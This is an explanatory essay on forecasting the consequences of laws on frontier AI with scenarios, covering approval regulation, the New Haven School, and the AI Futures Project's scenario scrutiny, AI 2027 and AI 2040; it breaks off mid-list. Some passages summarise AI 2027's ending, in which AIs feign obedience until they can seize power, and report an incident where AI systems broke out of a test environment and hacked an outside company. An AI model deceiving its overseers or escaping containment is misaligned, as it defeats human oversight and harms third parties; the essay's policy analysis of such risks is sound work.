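# Using scenarios to forecast the consequences of laws on advanced AI

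## What it means to forecast a law's consequences with scenarios

Forecasting a law's consequences with scenarios means writing out, before a legislature adopts the law, how events could plausibly unfold under each option, and comparing those futures with the goals the law should serve. In December 2026, for example, the US Congress faces the question of whether a company should need official approval before it releases a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Congress could require approval, ask for less, such as a published safety plan, or do nothing new. Doing nothing new counts as a legal option because it also has consequences.

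*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for such a law, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States already regulates new aircraft types and drugs this way. Under the proposal, a developer would apply for permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and if the results met the requirements, the regulator would allow release under stated conditions.

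A legislator who wants to know whether a law would do any good has to work out four things: the legal rule, the behaviour it causes, the outcome of that behaviour, and how well the outcome scores against a stated goal. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the first three in The Regulatory Review's *Compliance is the Bridge to Better Regulatory Outcomes*, where government acts, firms change what they do, and conditions in the world improve as a result. Choosing between laws also requires the fourth, because two laws can produce different outcomes that each look good by a different measure.

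### Where the chain can break

A forecast depends on how a rule would operate in practice, which can differ a good deal from its text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about one blueprint for a pre-release gate. The gate would bind only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The blueprint also relies on an industry of private assessors that someone would have to build from scratch. A rule can even be in force without applying to anyone. When *Certified Safe* came out in August 2024, the reporting duties in the executive order on AI then in force applied to no existing model, because no developer had yet used enough computation to cross the order's threshold.

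The next step is to forecast how developers would behave under the law. Researchers have estimated noncompliance with various environmental rules at 35 to 60 percent, according to Coglianese's essay. That range doesn't carry directly over to AI, where a regulator would be watching roughly five large developers rather than a whole industry's plants, but zero isn't a safe assumption either. Developers can also comply fully with a law without doing what its drafters had in mind. *Certified Safe* names unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, as one of the main obstacles to an approval regime. If a statute requires approval only before public release, a developer could keep its strongest model in-house for a year and use it for research without violating the statute.

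Even if the agency has the staff it needs and the companies obey, the outcome can still disappoint, because a test protects people only from what it measures. In 1937 the control laboratory of the S.E. Massengill company checked a new liquid form of a common strep drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and passed it. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* tells this story to explain why Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over new drugs in 1938. It is also a warning about approving AI models, because the proposal itself lists reliable experiments for them among the unsolved problems.

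Forecasting a law's consequences also means forecasting what would have happened without it. American air has become much cleaner over fifty years, but Coglianese cautions that the shift from manufacturing to services may explain part of the improvement. After a law has taken effect, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect by comparing places with and without it. *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies* (Coglianese and Bennear, 2005) describes one such comparison. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and a comparison with plants in other states linked these laws to a fall of roughly 30 percent in toxic releases.

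That result is a reason not to dismiss published AI safety plans as paperwork, but the analogy is limited. Lawmakers expected factories to find ways to cut their own costs through planning, and it is much less clear that safety work saves an AI developer money. There is also no comparison group before a law exists, so the forecaster has to write two scenarios, one with the law and one without.

The last link is scoring the predicted consequences against a goal. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that approval will delay each release by four months and stop one dangerous model in five years. That looks well worth the delay if the goal is to prevent mass-casualty attacks, but it may look like a serious loss if the goal is to keep American developers ahead of foreign ones. *Certified Safe* itself holds that an approval regime must keep the burden on American innovation small. *Evaluating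 Regulatory Performance* (Coglianese, 2023) argues that the best indicators almost always measure the ultimate problem that a regulation's makers set out to solve. Counts of models reviewed or fines collected are easier to get, but they measure only what the regulator did. Fewer than half of the OECD's member countries build clear benchmarks and indicators into new rules, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, so forecasters often have to choose the measure of success themselves.

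When a law depends on a chain of steps, the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. A forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that the agency can enforce the gate, an 80 percent chance that companies then behave as the drafters hoped, and an 80 percent chance that this behaviour then prevents the harm. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. But that is the chance of only one route to a good result. The law might help by another, for example if developers test more carefully because they expect an inspection that the agency never manages to carry out. Finding a weak step therefore refutes one account of how the law works without showing that the law will fail.

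### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario as a potential future situation that traces back to current events, trends and policies. Futures researchers classify scenarios in several competing ways. A widely used scheme from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts them by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

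Predictive scenarios deal with what will happen. FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists the two types that Börjeson's group identified, forecasts and what-if scenarios. What-if scenarios are the type that fits legislation. For example, a forecaster might ask how many months the typical frontier release will slip if Congress requires approval starting in 2028. A forecaster who attaches a probability to the answer has made a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely an outcome is if lawmakers adopt a particular law. If Congress passes the law, forecasters can eventually judge the estimate against what happened.

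Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, and they usually come in sets. One scenario might place the approval law in a world where freely downloadable foreign models match the American ones within months. In another, the developers hire away half of the agency's testers, or a single company pulls so far ahead that the regulator has nothing to compare that company's model with. The writer does not claim that any of these is likely. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news business, favours this kind of scenario for assessing AI's effects because it extrapolates from the present and gives policymakers a framework for developing and testing policies. FoAM's list divides exploratory scenarios into external ones, which vary circumstances outside the decision-maker's control, and strategic ones, which vary the decision. Comparing laws requires both, with each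 legal option run through each world.

Normative scenarios start from a desired future. The usual technique is backcasting, which means working backwards from that future to the steps it requires now. In *Reflecting Legal Futurology as a Scientific Approach to the Future of Law*, Šoltys (2026) gives the example of imagining a future in which courts routinely decide cases with a mix of human and artificial intelligence, and then asking what legislatures must do today, such as defining algorithmic transparency, to reach a desirable version of it. *Certified Safe* ends with something close to a backcast for the approval law, sorting its recommendations by how long before the regime starts they must be carried out. Better methods of evaluating models, a first specification of what makes a model ready for deployment, and research on tracking computation must come early. Stronger whistleblower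 protections and secure handling of company information by the regulator are needed only by the time the regime begins.

A preferred scenario, meaning a future that largely meets the stated goals, is normative. In its guidance, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends using one as a desired future for a policy to work towards. A dystopian scenario, in which the goals fail badly, is harder to classify. Its writer usually builds it forwards from the present, as in exploratory work, and then works back from the bad ending to the decision that could have prevented it. In one possible dystopia for the approval law, the agency reviews models slowly, so developers stop releasing their best systems and use them internally. By 2029, a few companies hold capabilities that the public and most of the government have never seen. The decision to revisit is the one to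 require approval for release but not for internal use.

Herman Kahn, the American defence analyst who did most to establish the scenario method, would not have called a prediction a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the word that way because many practitioners do. Critics told Kahn that scenarios can drift away from reality and become misleading, even dangerous. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) quotes his reply that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that such criticism should be aimed at particular bad scenarios, not at the method. But a legislator who uses scenarios to choose between laws must either believe something about how likely the scenarios are or find a law that holds up in all of them.

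### How this differs from predicting a verdict

Lawyers have long practised another kind of forecasting, predicting how a court will rule. This was a central concern of the American legal realists, a movement of jurists in the early twentieth century. Šoltys recounts that Karl Llewellyn and his allies thought social context made decisions predictable, while Jerome Frank and Joseph Hutcheson thought judges' personalities and moods made them unpredictable. Futures Garden's *Legal Foresight* describes a more recent approach called "predictive justice", in which software calculates the probability of a ruling from historical data.

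All of this takes the law as given and extrapolates from past cases to the next one. A forecast of a law's consequences varies the law instead, and usually has far fewer precedents to draw on. For example, courts have decided thousands of negligence cases, but governments have barely begun to require approval for frontier AI models.

The two tasks overlap at the first link of the chain, because a forecast of the law's effects has to include a guess at how courts would rule. Courts would settle whether "release" includes giving a model to a company's own staff, or whether the whole statute is constitutional. Judges can also use forecasts of consequences. Šoltys cites the American judge and scholar Richard Posner, who holds that a pragmatic judge weighs the likely social effects of each possible decision before choosing one.

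### Origins, and the choice in 2026

Scenario writing dates from the 1950s, when it was used in military planning, public policy analysis and business strategy, as Barnett and colleagues note. Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, wrote short accounts of how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Companies followed, most famously Shell. In 1971 Pierre Wack's team there showed managers what might happen if oil-producing countries sharply restricted supply. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* credits the exercise with helping Shell respond to the 1973 oil crisis faster than its competitors. Meanwhile, the political scientist Harold Lasswell proposed "policy sciences" that would help decision-makers clarify their goals and project where present trends were heading. Governments developed the impact assessment, a more official way to estimate a proposed law's effects before its adoption. Coglianese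 and Bennear report that US executive orders since Ronald Reagan's presidency have required economic analysis of new federal regulations likely to impose compliance costs of $100 million or more a year.

Forecasting the consequences of AI laws is pressing in December 2026 because AI is advancing quickly and the laws under consideration differ widely. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September that the technology "is advancing far more rapidly than we originally assumed it would" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He is promoting a bill, but a forecaster who wants Congress to slow down faces the same problem, since any scenario now has to describe models that do not exist yet. Schiff's bill would require approval before release, while a rival House bill would set no binding federal safety standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest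 AI bills yet*). US states and the European Union have also been making their own choices, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators on a milder requirement, that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

People hold four main positions on how lawmakers should handle such a choice. The New Haven School, the approach to law that Lasswell developed with Myres McDougal at Yale, would have a decision-maker project the future each legal option leads to and pick the option that best serves openly stated goals. Advocates of scenario scrutiny try to write a detailed, plausible story in which a single proposal makes things better, and they consider the proposal unready if nobody can write one. Scenario planners put little trust in any one story and look for robust options, which do acceptably in many futures even if they are the best in none. Defenders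 of general law want stable rules that apply to everyone alike, and they do not think a legislature should base statutes on anyone's prediction of where a technology is going.

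## The case for judging each legal option by the future it leads to

The New Haven School holds that nobody can make law without forecasting, so lawmakers should forecast openly. In *Legal Education and Public Policy*, Lasswell and McDougal (1943) argued that every policy proposal rests partly on a picture of recent changes and partly on expectations about future ones. For example, a senator who votes against requiring approval for frontier models, saying only that existing law is good enough, is relying on a belief about what the models of 2028 will be able to do, even if the senator never states it. Lasswell and McDougal also criticized law teachers who said that policy was no business of a law school. They wrote that these teachers did have a policy, which was to keep existing institutions as they were, and wanted it "smuggled in, without insight or responsibility."

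Lasswell, who had no law degree, and McDougal, a law professor, were writing in the middle of the Second World War, when American law schools were almost empty, and they wanted to use the pause to turn legal training into training for policy-making. They complained of a failure of foresight. Despotism had spread despite years of warnings, and they thought lawyers shared the blame because lawyers advise nearly everyone who makes policy. According to *The Continuing Influence of the New Haven School* (Hathaway, 2007), Richard Falk, a former student of McDougal's, gave the School its name in the mid-1960s. The founders' fullest statement, *Jurisprudence for a Free Society*, came out only in 1992, fourteen years after Lasswell's death. Hathaway quotes its aim of a jurisprudence "relevant to establishing demanded public order", which meant shaping the world as well as describing it.

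The premise that lawmakers always forecast is hard to deny. But it supports the School's conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because writing down a belief about 2028 doesn't make it more accurate. Writing it down does let other people criticize it before the vote and check it afterwards, and much of the School's method is meant to make that easier.

### The standpoint of the person who decides

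Suppose Congress passes the approval law. A developer's lawyer then wants to know whether giving a model to a subsidiary counts as releasing it, because the company has to obey the law. But the senators who draft the law have no text to consult about what should count as a release, so they have to choose a definition and accept the consequences.

Michael Reisman, who joined the two founders in the early 1960s, complains that positivism, the tradition that identifies law with the rules officials lay down, covers only the lawyer's side of this. González (2019) quotes him at length in *Law as a Means to Human Flourishing*. To the person who must obey, law is a body of commands, and the hard questions are what a command means and when it binds. The decision-maker has to ask which choice is appropriate for the community, and works the rules into that choice as messages about what the community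 wants, some weightier than others. González adds a democratic reason for taking the decision-maker's standpoint: if law consists of human choices, everyone is to some degree a decider.

Lasswell and McDougal (1971) give another reason in *Criteria for a Theory About Law*. Legal rules commonly come in opposing pairs, so the rules alone often leave the outcome open. For example, one rule holds people liable for harm they could have foreseen, and another excuses them when someone else's free act came between their conduct and the harm. Choosing between the two has consequences, and the School would rather have the decision-maker examine those consequences than pretend that the rules determined the choice.

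The founders also defined a decision as law only if the community accepts the decision-maker's authority and the decision takes effect to a significant degree in practice. Lasswell and McDougal called a decision that has authority but no effect "not law but pretense". An approval requirement that the agency has no staff to enforce barely counts as law under that definition.

Lasswell and McDougal want scholars and congressional analysts, whose role is neither to obey the law nor to decide what it should be, to study the decision without adopting the assumptions of the people involved in it. They also want them to allow for how their own class, culture, personality and earlier exposure to crisis affect their judgment. For example, someone who spent ten years at an AI company will find some futures easier to imagine than others.

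### The five tasks

In 1943 Lasswell and McDougal wanted law students to learn three kinds of thinking, about goals, trends and causes. By 1971 they had expanded the list to five tasks.

The first task, clarifying goals, should produce a list of events that an observer could recognise if they happened, sorted into the short, middle and long term. "Safe AI" is too abstract for this list, and both sides of the approval debate could endorse it. Lasswell and McDougal warned that anyone can manipulate a very abstract statement to support whatever specific aim they like. They also thought it a waste of time to derive goals from philosophical or religious first principles, because people who disagree about the foundations can often cooperate on the goals. They instead postulated the goal of human dignity, which they defined as the widest possible sharing of eight things people want: power, wealth,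 respect, well-being, affection, skill, rectitude and enlightenment. Critics call those goals partisan, but a lawmaker with different goals can carry out the task in the same way.

Describing past trends shows how close earlier decisions came to the goals. Legal researchers usually group cases by legal concept, but Lasswell and McDougal would group them by facts: what event led to the claim, what the claimants asked for, what the decision-makers did, and what happened afterwards to everyone affected. A study of approval laws that used this method might compare drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Separate statutes govern them, but in each case an official has to judge a complicated product that its maker understands better than the official does.

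The third task is to explain the trends by analysing the conditions behind them. Lasswell and McDougal wrote in 1943 that a trend doesn't cause anything and only registers the relative strength of the forces that produce it. Someone who noticed in 1939 that the world was heading for war did not yet have scientific knowledge, because that would require comparing many periods of war and relating them to the conditions that caused them. The founders distrusted single-factor explanations, and Marxism was their main example. But they relied on one general assumption, the "maximization postulate", which holds that people respond, within their abilities, in the way they expect will leave them best off. This is a useful prompt for a forecaster of AI laws to ask what each company would gain by complying with a law and what it would gain by finding a way round it.

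Projecting future developments produces several alternative pictures of the future, which Lasswell called developmental constructs. *Law as a Means to a Public Order of Human Dignity* (Wiessner, 2009) describes them as ranging from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. The forecaster should never extend a trend without asking whether the forces behind it will continue. Lasswell and McDougal warned that extrapolation without this check may give "destructive illusion rather than genuine forecast".

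The last task is to invent new options and describe what each one gains and loses on every goal. Lasswell and McDougal recommended techniques for inventing them, including free association, random combinations of ideas, and alternating hard concentration with breaks from the problem. These techniques address the risk that legislative staff will compare only the bills already proposed.

The tasks don't have to be done in this order. The founders expected them to partly overlap, with each correcting the others. Wiessner describes a version that begins by defining the problem and listing who is claiming what against whom. He thinks this would help legislators a good deal, because otherwise lobbyists for powerful, organised interests cloud their view of the problem, and they overlook people without lobbyists.

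### Developmental constructs and the garrison state

A developmental construct is a provisional picture of where present trends may lead, which its author expects to revise as events unfold. Lasswell contrasted it with extending separate curves, such as population or industrial output, into the future by a fixed rule. Someone writing a construct also looks at the curves, but then has to imagine how a whole society would fit together. In the best-known example, *The Garrison State*, Lasswell (1941) considered the possibility that the world was moving towards states in which soldiers, or "specialists on violence", would take over from the businessmen who had dominated industrial society.

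Much of Lasswell's argument starts from the bomber. Once aircraft could reach cities, civilians ran the same risks as troops, and a country at war became a single technical enterprise whose factories mattered as much as its regiments. Officers would therefore have to learn civilian management. They would also have to worry constantly about morale, since assembly lines are easy to sabotage. Lasswell expected the rulers to flatten incomes somewhat, so that people who shared the danger kept the will to fight and produce. They would declare unemployment abolished, give everyone a duty to work, and put unskilled labourers and political suspects into compulsory labour gangs. Plebiscites would replace elections, and if any large assembly survived, it would meet briefly each year to ratify the leadership's decisions. Factories would run at a steady rate, but the rulers would hold back consumer goods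 and rely on war scares to keep people willing to do without. Scares that never end in violence eventually lose their force, and Lasswell thought the ruling class would then want some bloodletting.

He also included opposing forces. Senior officers with high incomes might come to prefer ceremony to fighting, because a real war could force them to accept a smaller share of income. Scientists and engineers would keep inventing, which would make the garrison state less rigid than ancient military states.

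Lasswell called all this a picture of the probable, "no dogmatic forecast", and said it might be less probable than some others. He wrote that a rational person would compare it with rival pictures and assign a probability to each, but he did not give a number for his own.

He published a future he found repugnant because he thought that people who saw it coming might act in time. In his view, a friend of democracy would do everything possible to delay the garrison state and, if that failed, would try to save as many democratic values as possible inside it. Scholars in particular could use the scenario to decide what to study first. If soldiers might soon run modern states, it was urgent to find out how earlier societies had taught their soldiers civilian habits, and which attempts had failed.

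Lasswell also meant the research programme as a way to revise the picture. He wanted data on the skills of ruling groups in different countries. He left open whether Japan, Germany, Russia or the United States would change first, whether the change would require a violent revolution, and whether it would end in a few huge garrison states or a single world state. Two years later, Lasswell and McDougal were already stating the construct as a conditional, in which the garrison state would prevail "if militarization continues". Lasswell returned to it in "The Garrison State Hypothesis Today", one of four pieces in his *Essays on the Garrison State* (1997). *The Garrison State in America* (Fitch, 1985) used content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, to track one element of the construct, the expectation of violence.

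In his 1941 essay, Lasswell did not say what would have made him drop the idea. Germany and Japan, two of his four candidates, lost the war in 1945, and West Germany and Japan then became parliamentary democracies under civilian rule. The United States kept a very large military, but it also kept its elections and legislature, and its shops stayed well stocked. A critic can call this a failed forecast, while an admirer can answer that people saw the danger and avoided it. Neither can win the argument, because Lasswell gave no date or probability. A legislator who borrows the technique for AI should write down a date, a probability and the observations that would count against the scenario.

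### An illustration: who answers for harm done by an AI agent

Lasswell raised the question of human rights for robots in his 1956 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, yet published applications of the School's method to AI are hard to find. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* applies legal theory to AI, but it draws mainly on Cass Sunstein and Ronald Dworkin, who held that law rests on principles as well as rules. It is also about what AI designers and legal theorists can learn from each other, rather than which law a legislature should pass.

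The five tasks can still be tried on a question of AI law. Suppose a small accounting firm lets an AI agent pay its clients' bills without asking anyone first. The agent falls for a forged invoice and sends $40,000 of a client's money to a criminal. A legislature could leave the client to prove that somebody was careless. It could make the accounting firm pay whether or not it was careless, or put that duty on the agent's developer.

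A lawmaker might begin with three goals: injured people get their money back within a year, the rate of such accidents is falling within five years, and small firms can still afford agents.

AI agents have little legal history, so she looks for trends in older cases with similar facts, in which one party profits from an activity that hurts someone else. Employers have long had to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. During the twentieth century, many legislatures and courts also made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, and employers for injuries at work. In all these cases, the injured person can collect without showing that the business itself was careless.

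Next she asks what made those rules workable. The businesses that paid could usually foresee the accidents, do something to prevent them, and insure against the rest. This is only partly true of AI agents. The developer can improve the model, but the accounting firm decides how much money the agent may move. Insurers also need accidents to be mostly independent. If one faulty update makes the same agent accept the same forgery at ten thousand firms in an afternoon, the insurer faces all of those claims at once.

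Now she can write scenarios for developer liability. In a hopeful one, the big AI companies respond by adding spending limits and having a human check unusual payments, and losses fall. In a grim one, they stop selling payment agents to small firms, which switch to free models that anonymous programmers have modified, and a client who loses money finds nobody to sue. The outcome depends heavily on what share of agents run on models whose developer victims can't sue. If accidents are equally common across all models, developer liability leaves 5 percent of victims unpaid when that share is one in twenty, and half of them unpaid when it is one in two.

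The grim scenario suggests an option outside the original three. The law could require the accounting firm to carry insurance that pays the client at once, and let the insurer recover the money from the developer if the agent's records show that it ignored the firm's limits. Clients do better under this rule, and both businesses have a reason to take care. But small firms have to pay a premium, and insurers might run out of money after the ten thousand forgeries in one afternoon. If the legislature promises public funds for that case, taxpayers carry part of the risk, and the lawmaker has to revisit her goals, which did not cover taxpayers.

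### Whether the method can discipline a decision

Defenders of general law reject the aim of judging each legal option by the future it leads to. A legislator who accepts that aim can still object that using scenarios takes too long and doesn't produce an answer.

The full framework is much bigger than the illustration suggests. Lasswell and McDougal ask analysts to describe any decision process under seven headings: the participants, their perspectives, the situations in which they meet, their resources, their strategies, the immediate outcomes and the long-term effects. Crossing these headings with the eight values gives 56 boxes. Lasswell and McDougal also divide lawmaking and its administration into seven functions, from gathering intelligence to appraising results, which brings the total to 392 boxes, and the contents of each might differ at the local, national and global levels. They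 never told anyone to fill in every box, but they gave no rule for deciding which to leave empty.

Even admirers found the movement's writing hard to understand. In his preface to Derrig's *The New Haven School* (2025), a history of the movement, Nehal Bhuta calls its texts "prolix, turgid, and frequently inscrutable". He quotes Rosalyn Higgins, a follower of McDougal's who became president of the International Court of Justice and who found the founders' language "quite simply, incomprehensible".

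People who know the approach well can reach opposite conclusions with it, which is a more serious problem than bad prose, since prose can be fixed. Early adherents disagreed sharply over the Vietnam War, as Wiessner acknowledges, with John Norton Moore and Richard Falk on opposite sides. The five tasks don't specify how much wealth to give up for a given gain in respect, or how likely a bad future must be before it outweighs a good one, so a lawmaker who has already made up her mind can choose weights that support her decision.

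Members of the School have replied to some of these criticisms. Lasswell and McDougal limit the labour by telling the decision-maker to trace wider effects only "to the degree that economy permits". Wiessner (2010), in *The New Haven School of Jurisprudence*, addresses the lack of a definite answer by describing the approach as a heuristic for inventing policy alternatives, which helps people search for a solution without guaranteeing one. Reisman, Wiessner and Willard (2007), in *The New Haven School*, defend the approach with a proverb that the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping made famous, that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. They write that they would happily use a better approach but haven't found one so far.

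The first of these replies is weak, since "economy" could justify any omission. The other two are more persuasive, and they fit how the School's members work. Wiessner reports that Reisman often leaves the formal framework out of his writing and uses conventional legal argument when he sits as an arbitrator. Higgins took two ideas from the framework, that law is a process and that it serves social purposes, and relied on them for the rest of her career.

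On this lighter reading, the five tasks are a checklist of what a lawmaker is likely to forget. A small team could work through it in a few days for a minor bill and in months for a major one. It would show when a bill's sponsors cannot state a recognisable goal, or have never asked why the trend they dislike is happening. To choose between two bills that both survive those questions, the lawmaker also needs a probability for each construct, which Lasswell recommended but did not supply, and weights for the goals, which the five tasks do not provide. She should settle both before she works out which bill scores better.

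## The case for testing a proposed AI law in one detailed story

A lawmaker who follows the New Haven School has to describe several futures, estimate how likely each one is, and decide how much each goal matters. For scenario scrutiny, she only has to try to write one plausible story in which a single proposal helps. If she can't, the proposal is probably flawed. The name comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo runs.

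The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a story of about 50 pages that starts in 2025 and soon proceeds month by month. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research in 2027, and its systems then improve very quickly. In one ending, the AIs pretend to be obedient until they have enough power to stop pretending, and humanity dies out. In the other, OpenBrain slows down in time, but a few people end up with power that nobody can take back. *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. The story also gives anyone with a proposed law a ready-made setting in which to test that law.

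### Two questions for the writer

A story's writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. If a company in the story could escape a law by training its models abroad, the writer must either let it leave or explain why it stays.

People and governments sometimes act against their own interests, out of ignorance or because they fail to coordinate. The AI Futures Project allows for this in a scenario, as long as the writer gives the reason. One reader replied under the essay that the equilibrium question stops being useful with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs seemed to that reader to follow ego or whim more than national interest. This is a fair warning against assuming that governments always act rationally, but a writer can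 include impulsive decisions in a story too. The story might then show that a law works only if no president ever acts on impulse, which its sponsors would want to know.

### Weaknesses that a story can expose

Some proposals turn out to have very little content when someone tries to write them out as a story. The essay's example is a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as a person can). Few people will object to democracy, but anyone writing the story has to specify which countries join and who decides when to train a new model, and the proposal's author may find that she has never thought about either. The essay calls such phrases "applause lights", though it grants that some plans for multinational development have real content.

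Other proposals, such as retraining programmes for workers displaced by AGI, depend on a bad analogy with earlier machines, which destroyed some jobs and created others. Suppose that AI can do all office work. Unlike the power loom, it could then also do the office jobs that displaced workers might retrain for. Those workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers specifically want a human. The writer of the scenario then has to ask whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long automated researchers will take to build robots that can do the manual ones.

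A proposal can also leave out what happens after it succeeds. Many American strategies for AI aim to beat China to AGI, and the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks, "Then what?" Suppose the United States wins, and China responds with an emergency programme that will catch up in a year. The American government could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, threaten to bomb them, sell China a license, or just enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. These choices lead to very different worlds, and a plan to win the race doesn't specify which one to make.

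Optimistic assumptions are harder to see, especially when they concern someone else's motives. A person who proposes an international agreement on AI safety may forget that the countries signing it were recently racing each other and will probably look for ways out of it. The AI Futures Project recommends looking for such assumptions by asking "what if" questions about the finished story. What if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slower than expected, and China has time to build its own supply of chips?

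### A pause that needed a technology first

The essay's most useful example comes from its authors' work on a new scenario, this time about what governments should do. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. But neither country would trust the other to stop, so a solid agreement would need a way to check what was happening inside the other's data centres, and much of the technology for that did not exist. When the authors noticed this inconsistency, they added an earlier episode, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

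The change to the plot also led the authors to revise their view of what governments should do now, because if the pause depends on the technology, someone has to start building it years before anyone is ready to negotiate. Two months later, Marsh turned this into specific proposals in a guest post on the group's blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. He proposed a registry of where the world's AI chips are and who owns them, and public money for equipment that would make a data centre "inference-only", able to run existing models but not to train new ones. Kokotajlo has said that limiting the bandwidth between the chips could achieve this, because it makes training extremely inefficient. Installing and inspecting the equipment would require an agency with a few thousand vetted staff.

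This is good evidence that writing a story can improve a plan, although it is only one case and the people who reported it also promote the method. A careful negotiator might have spotted the same gap without writing fiction. But an abstract plan can list a pause and a verification programme without anyone noticing which has to come first, while the order is hard to miss in a story with dates.

### Where liability law drops out of the story

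The essay is more critical of liability. Late in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 internally to make its research 50 times faster. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using the system, but it loses its lead if it shuts the system down.

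Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2026 that made frontier developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they had not been careless. The AI Futures Project grants that such a law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier in the story, but it can't see what the law would do at this point. OpenBrain's managers are worried about the next two months, while lawsuits take years, and there may be no court left to make them pay if they lose control of the AI.

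An approval law limited to public releases wouldn't help here either, because OpenBrain never releases Agent-4. A law that also covered internal use would at least involve an official at the right moment, but that official would face the same dilemma about DeepCent.

A supporter of liability could reply that the story is implausible. If the main danger is people misusing AI, courts will still be working after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to prevent it. Liability also matters a great deal in more ordinary cases, such as when the accounting firm's AI agent paid a forged invoice in the illustration of the five tasks. A supporter could also reply that liability was never meant to stop a race, and that it solves one part of the problem while other laws deal with the rest.

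The authors accept both points, and say their real concern is with people who fear a race and misaligned AI but still offer liability as the answer. For a law that helps only at the margin, they suggest a different test. The writer adds the law to her default story, and if the ending doesn't change, she looks for another story in which the law makes a difference. Then she asks how likely that story is and how much she had to change the default one to produce it.

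A legislature would usually need this second test, because few bills try to settle the whole future of AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he mainly had in mind ambitious visions for handling AI, rather than specific bill text. But the second test depends on how likely the story's future is, which can't be learned from the story itself. Someone who thinks misuse is the likelier danger and someone who expects a race can both apply the method correctly to the same liability bill and disagree about its value, though they will at least have learned that they disagree more about the future than about the law.

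### The recommended scenario and the laws in it

The October 2025 essay promised a scenario about what the US government should do, along with a "policy playbook". The AI Futures Project published the scenario, *AI 2040*, on July 9, 2026, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction". More than a dozen supplements, on subjects such as verification and economics, seem to have replaced the playbook. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, so superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

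Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by an *AI 2027* co-author, explains that the plot assumes America makes only good choices, while everyone else acts naturally and tries to thwart America whenever they would benefit. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. The technology for monitoring these centres would take one or two years to get ready, so the story needs the earlier verification programme.

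The deal is designed on the expectation that someone will cheat. The paper estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The countries therefore have to use that time to make AI safe before a hidden project gets there.

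The plan gives both countries kill switches for all the new data centres, a provision that came from asking what happens if the deal collapses, perhaps in a crisis over Taiwan. By then the world would have far more chips than when the deal began, so a renewed race would move faster. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make the race about ten times as fast. For anyone who distrusts the switches, he offers what he calls a very dumb alternative. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada, where America could do the same.

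Critics have also raised the question about incentives against the plan itself. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan wins China over by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese firms time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions.

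Friedman's objection is the more damaging one for a legislator. The group deliberately, and openly, tested everyone's incentives except those of the American government, which would have to act first. That is a sensible way to find out what a plan would do if someone adopted it, but it doesn't tell Congress whether anyone will. Kokotajlo himself gives Plan A, the group's name for the deal, only an 18 percent chance, up from 15 percent before a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked an outside company.

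For a book-length answer to what America should do, *AI 2040* has surprisingly little domestic law in it. Before the deal with China, Congress passes an "AI Transparency Act of 2027" and some other small reforms. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was possibly a mistake, because domestic rules might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. In August 2026 the group tried to fill the gap with *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers four options:

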